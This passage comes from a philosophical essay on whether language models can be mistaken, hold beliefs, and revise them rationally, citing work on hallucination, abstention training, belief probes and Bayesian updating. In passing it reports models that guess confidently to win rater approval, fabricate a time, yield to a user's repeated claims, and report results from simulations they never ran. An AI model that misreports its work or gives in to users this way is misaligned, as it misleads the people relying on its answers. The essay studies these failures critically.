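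This assumes that training is the right kind of history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as artificial selection, in which a set of weights has the function of minimising the loss, a number that measures how badly the network did on its training examples. It concedes that mutations in nature are random, whereas the training algorithm moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) is more cautious, and says that models more clearly learn than undergo the relevant kind of selection. But learning may be enough. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Nicholas Shea counts learning from feedback among the processes that can set a standard of success, alongside natural selection and whatever helps a single organism persist. In all of these processes,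 a behaviour becomes stable because of its results.

A well-known objection comes from Davidson, who imagined a freak accident that assembles Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person. Swampman has no history, so on this theory his heart has no function and his thoughts are about nothing, though he walks and talks like anyone else. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce an existing chatbot's weights, the copy would give the same answers about the museum, but on this theory none of them could be mistaken. A defender can accept this odd result, since no actual chatbot came about that way.

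History may not be enough either. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that the theory also requires something downstream to use the state in the right way, and that it takes this organised use for granted. Someone planning a Monday visit uses a chatbot's answer about opening hours, but nobody used the network's outputs that way while it was learning to predict text.

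### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, the loss is the average negative log probability that the network gave to each word that actually came next:

L = −(1/*N*) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The actual next word adds about 0.11 to the sum if the network gave it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if the network gave it 0.1.

Suppose the museum is open on Mondays, but 70% of the passages that begin "On Mondays the museum is" continue with "closed" and only 30% with "open". If the network gives "closed" a probability of *q* and "open" the rest, its average loss on that word is

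−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. A network that gave the true word, "open", a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 1.64, and training would push it back towards the falsehood. A chatbot that always chose the trained network's most likely word would tell every visitor that the museum is closed.

Real passages contain clues that this example leaves out. If the museum's own pages have "open" and old travel blogs have "closed", the network can lower its loss by learning to recognize which kind of page it is reading. It may also learn a good deal about which sources agree. But it still has to continue the blogs with "closed", because the loss measures how well it predicts each writer, including the ones who are wrong.

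Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a network trained on a finite, error-free text should still produce falsehoods if its probabilities match the text well. Their proof uses the network to sort statements, counting a statement as valid if the network gives it a high enough probability. The network's error rate when producing text is at least roughly twice the rate at which this method misclassifies statements. The method works well for spelling, which follows patterns, but badly for birthdays, which follow none and have 364 wrong dates for each right one. In a simplified model of such facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the network should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

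A network that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid these errors, but it would predict text very poorly. So the first stage of training selects for a standard other than truth, even when everything in the text is true. *The Vector Grounding Problem* distinguishes proximate from ultimate functions, which makes a reply possible. A heart's proximate function is to pump blood, which serves its ultimate function of keeping the animal alive. Predicting words could similarly serve a further function that involves the world, and the paper considers later training on human feedback as one possible source of that function.

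### Approval and correctness

Whether training on human ratings favors true answers depends on whether the raters check them. If a model is asked whether a museum is open, a rater who looks up the hours will prefer the correct answer, while one who doesn't will choose the answer that reads better.

In *The Polite Liar* (2025), DeVilling argues that raters mostly reward fluency and confidence and mark down admissions of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise holds that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. The evidence is more mixed than either paper suggests. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which this training made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But they also reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after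 reinforcement learning. Before it, the model was well calibrated, so answers it gave a 70% probability, for example, were right about 70% of the time.

On Shea's version of the function account, what a habit of answering is directed at depends on why the habit became stable. Where raters checked the facts, it became stable partly because the answers were true, but where they did not check, truth made no difference to the reward. The same model's answers could therefore be directed at truth on subjects that raters can easily look up, and only at approval on subjects they can't. A critic may say that even the careful raters selected for "answers that a checker accepts" rather than for true answers. The same difficulty arises with frogs. The flies that fed a frog's ancestors were also small, dark and moving, so it is hard to say whether the frog's nerve cells have the function of detecting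 flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things.

Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, however appealing the answer sounds. This is the clearest case of training that selects for being right, although the program would reward a wrong answer if the answer key contained the same mistake, and it usually ignores how the model reached its answer. Most of what people ask chatbots about can't be checked this way.

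### Why guessing pays

Even with a perfect answer key, training can reward correct answers without discouraging wrong ones. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of answering correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then guessing earns *p* points on average, which beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero. William James pointed out in 1896 that gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones are separate aims, and that someone may care about one more than the other. This scoring rule rewards only the first aim.

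Kalai and colleagues think this is the main reason that models still make things up after the later stages of training. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine marked every answer right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. Developers choose their data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so benchmarks influence models without directly adjusting their weights. On the function account, these choices are a second round of selection, which favours models that guess.

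OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

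The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model what it is, and take off *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for an attempt is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right about the museum expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. A threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9.

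*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. All four abstained more when the instructions set a higher threshold, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always wrote "I don't know". The paper also tests a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the precaution reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the precaution improved the score at every penalty.

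### Are models indifferent to truth?

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes liars, who have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Several philosophers have applied the word to chatbots. One of their arguments is that a chatbot is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, and if it has some, its design suggests that they are to produce convincing text. On this view, a chatbot can often be right and still be indifferent to truth, because good bullshit contains plenty of truth.

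DeVilling attributes the indifference to truth to training on human ratings, in which, he argues, truth makes no difference to the reward. He describes a chatbot that was asked the time in Tokyo and replied that it was 3:47 in the afternoon. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it apologised and agreed. DeVilling also argues that good calibration would not solve the problem. A model could be perfectly calibrated, answering correctly 35 of the 50 questions to which it gives a confidence of 70%, and still word all 50 answers as flat statements of fact, so that the reader would not see how confident it was.

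The first half of the dilemma proves very little. A pocket calculator has no intentions, but it would be strange to call it indifferent to arithmetic, because its purpose is to give correct sums. The critics recognise that more is needed, and some also appeal to function, comparing training with artificial selection and concluding that a chatbot's function is to imitate human speech. The charge of indifference to truth then depends on what training selects for. It fits training on text prediction well and training on human ratings partly, but it doesn't fit training on checkable answers, where the reward depends on being correct. DeVilling says his analysis concerns human feedback and that he offers no new data.

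A student who fills in every blank on an exam wants the right answers, but she considers a wrong answer and a blank equally bad. Training that scores success as 1 and everything else as 0 produces the same indifference, which would explain the example of the time in Tokyo nearly as well as a disregard for truth would. If this indifference is the cause, rewarding honest abstention should change how models answer, and researchers tested that in 2026.

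### Training models to admit ignorance

The obvious method is to reward a model with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a value between them, *c*, for "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) set *c* to 0.4 and trained a small Qwen model by a standard method. The model ended up abstaining on every training problem. Once a model abstains almost every time, it rarely produces a correct answer for the algorithm to reward, so the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from.

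Their own method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − *c*) ln *p*ₛ + *c* ln(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₛ is the probability that the model answers correctly and *p*ₑ the probability that it answers wrongly. The logarithm of *p*ₛ falls without limit as *p*ₛ approaches zero, so if the model stops solving problems, training still pushes it strongly to start again. With this method and the same *c*, the small model finished training with 21% correct answers and 58% abstentions.

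The researchers then trained a larger model, with four billion weights, to follow instructions about how careful to be. They tested it on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. When they told it to attempt every problem, it got 79.1% wrong. When they told it to be careful and avoid guessing, it got 8.9% wrong, and its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It must therefore have left at least 73% of the problems unanswered when told to be careful, which is reasonable for a model that could solve at most about a fifth of them.

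Although all the training problems were mathematical, the caution carried over to other subjects. The researchers tested the models on questions in fields such as history and medicine that nobody could reliably answer as posed. They used the F1 score, which is high when a model abstains where it should and only there. The score rose from 0.472 at a low setting of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary chat model of the same size. This is some encouraging evidence that training on checkable answers may affect uncheckable ones, but the models were small and the researchers did not try long tasks.

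GracefulRL also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR, a method that trains a model to state its confidence *q* along with its answer. In RLCR, the reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%. The average reward is highest when the model states its true probability of being right, so RLCR rewards a kind of accuracy about the model itself. To get abstentions from RLCR for the comparison, the researchers discarded answers whose stated confidence fell below a cutoff.

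Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with reinforcement learning. They scored Qwen3-14B's responses to factual questions by a rule with the same break-even point as Kalai and colleagues' penalty. Twelve training runs, each using 504 questions, produced no consistent gain. They did better by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On a set of trivia questions, a filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The selector released answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those were wrong. Per hundred questions, the selector therefore released about 26 correct answers and the filter about 16, while each released between four and five wrong ones.

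The selector generalized poorly. On a second set of questions, it beat the filter but scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. As Terven and colleagues note, a scoring rule can make answering worthwhile only when the model is likely to be right, but it doesn't ensure that the model can tell when that is.

### Can a developer's standard be the model's own?

Suppose a developer trains a model in this way and it wrongly tells a visitor that the museum is closed. The answer fails by the standard that training selected for, but a sceptic will say that this standard belongs to the developer. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high is faulty because people want to know the temperature. The error makes no difference to the thermometer, whereas an animal dies if its heart fails. The view that success is whatever is good for the system comes, according to *Can structural correspondences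 ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, from work on living organisms. On that view, a model seems to have no standard of its own, since nothing goes badly for it when its answers are false. The developer also picked the value of *c*, and a different value would have made the same guess a success.

The opposite view is that a standard's origin does not determine whose it is. No animal chose what natural selection favoured in its ancestors, and children get their first standards of evidence from adults. On this view, a standard becomes the system's own when the system uses it to govern its behaviour without outside help. The models that Arora and colleagues trained partly meet this condition, because after training they decided when to abstain without a checker. In their written reasoning, they sometimes said they were not confident of solving the problem just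 before they gave up. In Terven and colleagues' system, a separate selector decided when to abstain, so the standard would be less the answering model's own.

The careful model went back to guessing as soon as its instructions changed, and a sceptic can count this against it. But a careful person also guesses when told to make her best guess, and we don't conclude that she has stopped caring about the truth. Guessing when a user asked a plain question without inviting a guess would be stronger evidence against the model.

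The argument from what is good for the system would also imply that people cannot be mistaken when an error does them no harm. Yet a woman can be wrong about the opening hours of a museum in a city she will never visit. Her belief is mistaken because it is false. If a model had a false belief about the museum, it would be mistaken too, even if the error did it no harm. Rewarding a model for correct answers does not show that it has such a belief, since the reward depends only on the answer it gives.

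## Does a model have beliefs that the norms of rational revision could govern?

To have been mistaken about the museum, a model must have had some state that amounted to believing the museum was closed. We can often infer people's beliefs from their choices. A woman who would rather receive a dollar if the museum is open than if it is closed thinks it is more likely to be open. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method doesn't work for a language model, which cannot collect the dollar and might not care about it. But researchers can examine a model's workings much more closely than a person's, by recording and altering its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the model, and they propose four criteria that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief.

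### Four criteria for a belief

Researchers might find a pattern of activations that seems to mark some sentences as true and others as false. The pattern meets the criterion of accuracy if the sentences it marks as true are generally true, at least on questions whose answers the model ought to know, which exclude questions about free will or next year's economy. If the model's beliefs about ordinary facts were mostly false, they could not help explain why it performs so well.

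Coherence concerns how the marks fit together. If the pattern marks "The museum is open on Mondays" as true, it should mark "The museum is not open on Mondays" as false. It should also mark a reworded sentence the same way as the original, and its mark for a combination such as "The museum is open on Mondays and the library is closed" should fit its marks for the two parts.

The uniformity criterion requires the same pattern to mark truth in every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein say this criterion is partly for the researchers' benefit. A model might track truth in one way for cities and in another for numbers. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not read off what it believed about a new subject.

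The use requirement is that the model must draw on the pattern, as one draws on a belief, when it produces its answers. In one illustration, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's internal state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

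All four criteria come in degrees, and people don't meet them perfectly either.

### What a probe can miss

Researchers usually look for such a pattern by training a probe, which is a small classifier. They collect a few thousand statements, label each one true or false, run them all through the model and record the activations at one layer for each statement. They then train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone. If each record contained only two numbers, every statement would be a point on a sheet of paper, and the simplest kind of probe would look for a straight line separating the true statements from the false ones. Real records contain thousands of numbers, but the idea is the same. The researchers then test the probe on statements that they kept out of the training set.

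A probe can pass this test without having found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that did very well on statements without a "not", such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even though they had given the probes some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

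Ruling out the other properties that coincide with truth is much harder than adding negations to a set of statements, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is already settled. For these statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and nearly coincides with "believed by most Westerners". A probe that detected one of these properties would score well on the test but fail when we need it, for example if a museum changed its hours last week and nobody has updated the websites that list them. Checking for coherence doesn't solve the problem, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

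Later research found patterns that survive negation. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that large enough models separate true from false statements along a single direction in the space of activations, and that shifting a model's activations along that direction could change how it treated a statement. Another group concluded that there are two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede (2026) review the dispute in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* and see no consensus on whether these models have beliefs.

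Friedman and Duede also raise a problem that better statements would not solve. People sometimes accept a claim without believing it, treating it as settled for the purpose at hand. A teacher planning a school trip may proceed as if the museum were closed on Mondays because a wasted journey with thirty children would be much worse than an unnecessary change of date. Acceptance guides what she does, covers many subjects and has to be fairly consistent, so it could meet most of the criteria for belief. But acceptance shifts with the stakes, whereas belief should respond only to evidence. An experimenter could therefore hold the evidence fixed, tell the model that wrongly answering "open" would strand a school party, and see whether the internal mark on "open" moves or only the wording of the advice becomes more cautious. A probe alone cannot draw this distinction, and Friedman and Duede conclude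 that researchers must also observe how a model behaves across many situations.

### Bayes's rule

Suppose that a model does have a belief about Mondays. What should a doubt or a notice do to it? For beliefs that come in degrees, the usual answer is Bayes's rule. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. The rule says that when someone learns *E* and nothing else, her new credence in a claim should equal her earlier credence in that claim on the supposition that *E*:

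P_new(open) = P_old(open | *E*) = P_old(*E* | open) × P_old(open) / P_old(*E*)

It is easier to calculate with odds, the probability that the museum is open divided by the probability that it is closed:

new odds = old odds × P(*E* | open) / P(*E* | closed)

Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.2 that the museum is open on Mondays, which gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. In version A, the user says only that she thinks it is open. Perhaps 60% of users in her position would say this if the museum were open, and perhaps 30% would if it were closed, because people misremember. The remark is then twice as likely if the museum is open, so the odds double to 0.5, which is a credence of about 0.33.

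In version B, the user pastes in the official notice. Suppose the notice has a 95% chance of listing Monday hours if the museum is open and a 5% chance if it is closed, to allow for an outdated page. A notice listing Monday hours is then 19 times as likely if the museum is open, so the odds that it is open rise from 0.25 to 4.75 and the credence rises to about 0.83.

By this rule, the user's remark in version A should make the model a little less confident but should not change its answer. A model with a credence of 0.33 that the museum is open should reply that it is less sure than before but still thinks the museum is probably closed, since closed is still twice as likely as open. Replying "You are right, I was mistaken" would be wrong, even though the museum is in fact open.

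If the user repeats her remark, the repetition should barely change the model's credence. Someone who has just said that she thinks the museum is open will probably say so again if pressed, whether or not she is right, so the repetition multiplies the odds by roughly 1. A model that treated each repetition as independent evidence would double the odds every time. After five such remarks its credence would be about 0.89, higher than the notice alone could justify. Similarly, a notice and a remark together raise the credence to about 0.90 if the user formed her opinion independently, but if she got it from the notice, her remark adds nothing.

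### Changing as little as possible

Much of the time we simply believe something or don't, without a number attached. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how to revise beliefs of this kind, which philosophers call AGM after their initials. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences *K* that includes everything that follows from them. After she learns *p*, her beliefs form a new set, written *K* \* *p*. The theory's main requirements are these:

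- *K* \* *p* contains *p*, so she accepts the new information.
- *K* \* *p* is consistent, unless *p* contradicts itself.
- She changes as little as possible. She adds nothing that does not follow from *K* and *p* together, and if *p* is consistent with *K*, she gives up nothing.

When *p* conflicts with what a person already believes, she first removes just enough to make room for *p* and then adds it. Suppose a museum visitor believes that her leaflet is accurate, that it says the museum is closed on Mondays, and that students get in free. She therefore believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, but then learns that it is open. She has to give up that belief and at least one of her two beliefs about the leaflet, because together they imply that the museum is closed. She can keep her belief about students. Logic doesn't determine which belief about the leaflet she should drop. Under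 the theory, she should keep the more entrenched one, meaning the one she is more reluctant to lose. If she has the leaflet in her hand, she can see what it says, so she will conclude that it is inaccurate.

AGM offers much less protection than Bayes's rule against a model that gives in too easily, because it starts from the point at which someone accepts the new information. In version A, the new information could be "The museum is open", in which case the model should switch. Or it could be "The user thinks the museum is open", which is consistent with everything the model believed before, so nothing has to go. The theory leaves that choice to the believer. A model that adopted whatever each user last claimed, and then tidied up its other beliefs, could satisfy all three requirements. (Some later theories drop the rule that new information always wins.)

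The set *K* also doesn't record which beliefs rest on which. If the visitor believed the museum café was shut on Mondays only because she believed the museum was, these requirements let her keep the belief about the café after she gives up the one about the museum. A scorekeeper of Brandom's kind would say that she is no longer entitled to it.

### Which models ought to be coherent?

These standards may not apply to language models at all. A person with contradictory beliefs breaks a rule of logic, but a toaster can't break one because it isn't subject to any. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024, revised November 2025) argues that whether a model is like the person or the toaster depends on how developers trained it.

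Hofweber and colleagues argue that a state can be a belief only if truth is the standard for it. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake if she isn't, but someone who believes it has. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states that serve to help it predict. These may even include a detailed picture of the world. But if a simpler, false picture predicts the text better, then the false picture meets the standard that applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein disagree, because they think it can be enough that a state tracks truth and guides the output, whatever training selected for. They point out that people track the truth even though evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring.

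According to Hofweber and colleagues, truth can become the standard if developers fine-tune the model for truthfulness, connect it to the world through something like a camera, or train it on text chosen because it is true. They count training on human ratings as a way to make truth the standard, but concede that raters can reward only what they believe. A model might then have beliefs only about the subjects on which its raters checked the facts.

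The next step is to measure how strongly a model believes something. A model assigns probabilities to words, and a probability for the word "open" is not a credence that the museum is open. Hofweber and colleagues get from one to the other by asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and comparing its tendencies to agree and disagree. Let as(*p*) be the total probability of all the replies that amount to "yes", such as "yeah" and "indeed", and ds(*p*) the total for all the replies that amount to "no". The model's credence in *p* is then

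cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

If a model assigns a total probability of 0.12 to ways of agreeing that the museum is open on Mondays, 0.48 to ways of disagreeing, and the remaining 0.40 to remarks such as "I can't check opening hours", its credence is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48), or 0.2. The formula excludes the evasive replies. It also excludes phrases such as "I am quite sure", so that one can check separately whether the model's stated confidence matches its credence.

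As its inventors say, the formula measures only the belief a model reveals in its answers, so it would fail for a model that lied. It has a similar weakness in version A, where it registers a stronger belief if the model becomes more likely to say "yes" merely because users like agreement.

Hofweber and colleagues think these credences need not be coherent in a model that only predicts text, because its training texts contradict one another and a faithful model of them will reflect that. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions. If a model's states aim at truth, its credences should be coherent, as a person's should, because two contradictory beliefs cannot both be true.

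For credences, they borrow an argument from the philosopher James Joyce. The Brier score measures how far a set of credences is from the truth. It counts each true claim as 1 and each false claim as 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the credences. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that the museum is open on Mondays and also 0.6 that it is not. Whichever is true, its score is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it lowered both credences to 0.5, its score would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, which is closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that any credences that violate the laws of probability have a coherent alternative that is sure to be more accurate, so anything that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

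This makes a model that contradicts itself hard to interpret, because it may be failing to be coherent or succeeding at its earlier task of reproducing inconsistent text. Hofweber and colleagues report that, to address this, a companion study led by their co-author Peter Hase trained a model from scratch on partly artificial texts whose inconsistency the researchers controlled. The model's probabilities followed the degree of inconsistency in the texts.

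### Can text in the context be evidence?

Coherence concerns how beliefs fit together at one time, while Bayes's rule for learning tells a believer how to change beliefs over time in response to new evidence. Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of this second sort do not yet apply to language models. People get evidence by perceiving the world and by learning from others in conversation. A language model perceives nothing, and training it on pictures as well as text does not by itself give it perception. So it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Developers can change a model's beliefs by training it further or editing it, but then something outside the model has altered it, and the model has not responded to a reason. The resulting beliefs still ought to be coherent with one another.

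This argument overlooks in-context updating. When a user pastes in the museum's notice, the model's answer changes because of the notice's contents, without anyone retraining or editing the model. Hofweber and colleagues count being told things as a source of evidence for people, and reading a notice is one way of being told something. Someone who has never visited the city can learn the museum's hours from the same notice. Many models can also search the web and retrieve the museum's current page, whose contents neither the user nor the developer chose.

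The notice comes from outside the model, but it comes from outside a human reader too. An engineer's edit could install either answer, whereas if the notice had listed Monday as closed, a model that read it properly would not have changed its answer.

The best reply on behalf of Hofweber and colleagues is that nothing in the model has been revised. Its weights are the same as before the user pasted the notice, and if someone asks about the museum in a new conversation, its credence will be 0.2 again. On this view, the notice changed the question from "Is the museum open on Mondays?" to "Is the museum open on Mondays, given a notice that says so?" and left the model's belief as it was. A person can answer these two questions differently without changing her mind, since she may think the notice is a forgery and still say what follows if it is genuine. Perhaps a model likewise only ever supposes,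 rather than believes, what its context contains.

The reply would succeed if models treated everything in their context as given. But supposing that a notice is correct leads to different behaviour from weighing it as evidence. Someone who supposes that it is correct works out what follows from it, no matter who wrote it. Someone who weighs it as evidence asks how likely such a notice would be if the museum were closed, and so gives less weight to last year's notice or to one with an obviously forged letterhead. Experiments can show which of these a given model does.

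Satisfying Bayes's rule within one conversation is not trivial for a model either. *BED-LLM* (2025), a paper on getting models to gather information by asking good questions, distinguishes conditioning on something from depending on it. A model's answer always depends on its context, but the model conditions on that context only if its answer matches what follows from one consistent set of probabilities for the notice and the opening hours together. To test this, one can ask the model beforehand how likely such a notice would be if the museum were open and if it were closed, calculate what its credence should become, and then show it the notice. A model can fail this test, and *BED-LLM* found that models often fail to take proper account of what they have already learned in a conversation.

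Some philosophers doubt that norms of revision over time bind even people. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Richard Pettigrew, who holds that there are good arguments for *planning* to follow Bayes's rule, but none that someone who later departs from the plan is irrational. This doubt has less force for a language model. Before a conversation starts, its weights already settle how its probabilities will respond to any notice a user might paste in. The model therefore has something like a complete plan for responding to evidence, and that plan either fits Bayes's rule or does not. A norm for plans applies at a single time, and Hofweber and colleagues accept norms of that kind for models that aim at truth. The model did not choose its plan, which came from training, but its credences came from training too.

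So their conclusion seems too strong for a model that aims at truth and can read documents or search the web. Their reply does show that such a norm would govern the course of a single conversation. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to expect any particular stability while developers are still changing the weights, but suggest it may be reasonable to expect some coherence over time within a conversation.

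### An early experiment with small models

In 2023, before most of this debate, Betz and Richardson claimed in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* to have built language models that rationally revise their beliefs. They trained T5, a fairly small type of network that fills in missing words, from scratch on an artificial language with 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "is older than" and "is younger than". Fifteen simulated authors wrote the texts. Each had consistent opinions about the order of the named things, and they agreed on some and disagreed on others. Betz and Richardson made 60 collections of 100,000 texts and trained one model on each. They measured a model's credence that *a* is older than *b* by hiding the relation in "*a* … *b*" and reading off the probability the model gave to "is older than".

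The newly trained models were inconsistent, although every author had been consistent. Some failed more than 15% of the checks on chains such as "*a* is older than *b*, and *b* is older than *c*, so *a* is older than *c*". DebateLab@KIT's *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?*, a short account of the work, attributes this to how a model combines its authors' opinions. For example, one author might rank three museums from oldest to youngest as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and a third as C, A, B. Two of the three say that A is older than B, two say that B is older than C, and two say that C is older than A. Following the majority on each pair therefore produces beliefs that cannot all be true.

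Betz and Richardson then had the models train on their own output. At each of 300 steps, a program picked out some of a model's firmest opinions, had the model continue the text, and trained it on the sentences it produced, mixed with some of the original texts. The inconsistencies became less frequent. Betz and Richardson then introduced new evidence, a single statement that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. While the self-training continued, the models came to believe the statement fully and adjusted related opinions, roughly in the direction that their earlier conditional credences required. But they also shifted those conditional credences, which Bayes's rule forbids. Betz and Richardson call them at most "noisy Bayesian agents". Without the self-training, models that trained on the new statement together with a record of their old opinions ended up with credences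 that carried no information, and the measures of failure on chains more than quadrupled.

The experiment showed that a network that only fills in missing words can repair some of its own inconsistencies, and that writing out the consequences of its opinions helps it do so. It is weaker evidence of rational revision, because the training texts kept repeating the new statement, which pushed the models to accept it regardless of the grounds for it. Their later adjustments look more like restoring consistency, as AGM describes, than like weighing evidence. The researchers also produced the change by training the models' weights, so Hofweber and colleagues could class it as a change from outside. A defender could answer that the models wrote most of the texts themselves. Betz and Richardson list further limits, including the very simple language and large, unexplained differences between runs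 of the same model.

### What later experiments have added

Later studies put the evidence in the context instead of changing the weights. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models from five families that had been trained only to predict text. The larger and more capable models updated their credences more closely in line with Bayes's rule. A check reported in *AutoDiscovery* (2025) was less favourable. A model started with a strong opinion about a hypothesis and then received experimental evidence. Combining the two by Bayes's rule would have given a credence of 0.74, but the model's credence dropped to 0.51, as if it had no prior opinion. We would expect this result from a model that accepts what is in its context and doesn't retain its earlier credence.

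The most thorough test so far is *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026). It first checked whether models' stated probabilities were coherent by looking for sets of bets that were bound to lose. If a model says the museum is 60% likely to be open and 50% likely to be closed, it should be willing to pay $1.10 for two tickets, one that pays a dollar if the museum is open and one that pays a dollar if it is closed. Only one ticket can pay out, so the model would lose 10 cents either way. The researchers asked each model related questions about future events, either in separate conversations or all in one. In separate conversations, they found losing sets of bets in more than half of the 30 cases for almost every combination of model and rule. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was incoherent in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in only one case. This fits the view that if anything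 in these models has coherent credences, it exists within a conversation.

The researchers then tested revision. In one task, a model had to identify an invented type of protein from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities supplied. In another, it played Twenty Questions about animals, and the researchers compared its credences after each answer with those implied by its own estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. Models that had to answer immediately did badly on both tasks, ending with credences in the right answer at least 30 percentage points below an ideal reasoner's. When newer models could write out their reasoning first, they came very close to the correct credences on the simpler protein problems, and the best of them stayed mostly consistent for about ten rounds of Twenty Questions. On harder protein problems, models correctly identified that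 they needed a computer simulation, but some then reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code.

The protein task shows that a model can apply Bayes's rule to numbers it is given. A student can do the same in an exam without believing anything about proteins. Twenty Questions is closer to revising a belief, because the model produces the probabilities itself.

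Neither task reveals whether an internal belief produced the answers. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, looked for one. Their models recommended flights to a user with unknown preferences and saw after each round which flight the user wanted. They trained one model on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which were sometimes wrong because the assistant was still uncertain, and another on the user's true choices. On new problems, the first model agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time and the second 69%. The original model did little better than chance.

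Probes could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately in the one with the Bayesian teacher. To test whether that model used the estimate, the researchers inserted a different one into its activations, and its recommendations partly changed to match. The model that had learned from true answers contained more information about the user than its recommendations reflected, so relying on a probe would have meant attributing to it beliefs that it was not acting on. Even in the model with the Bayesian teacher, a more accurate probe estimate in a given conversation did not generally mean that the model's choices were closer to the ideal.

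## Are a model's statements assertions?

Believing something is different from asserting it. A museum attendant can believe that the museum is closed on Mondays without telling anyone, and she can tell a visitor that it is closed while believing that it is open. So even if researchers found the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays inside a model, they still wouldn't know whether the model asserts anything when it produces the sentence "The museum is closed on Mondays."

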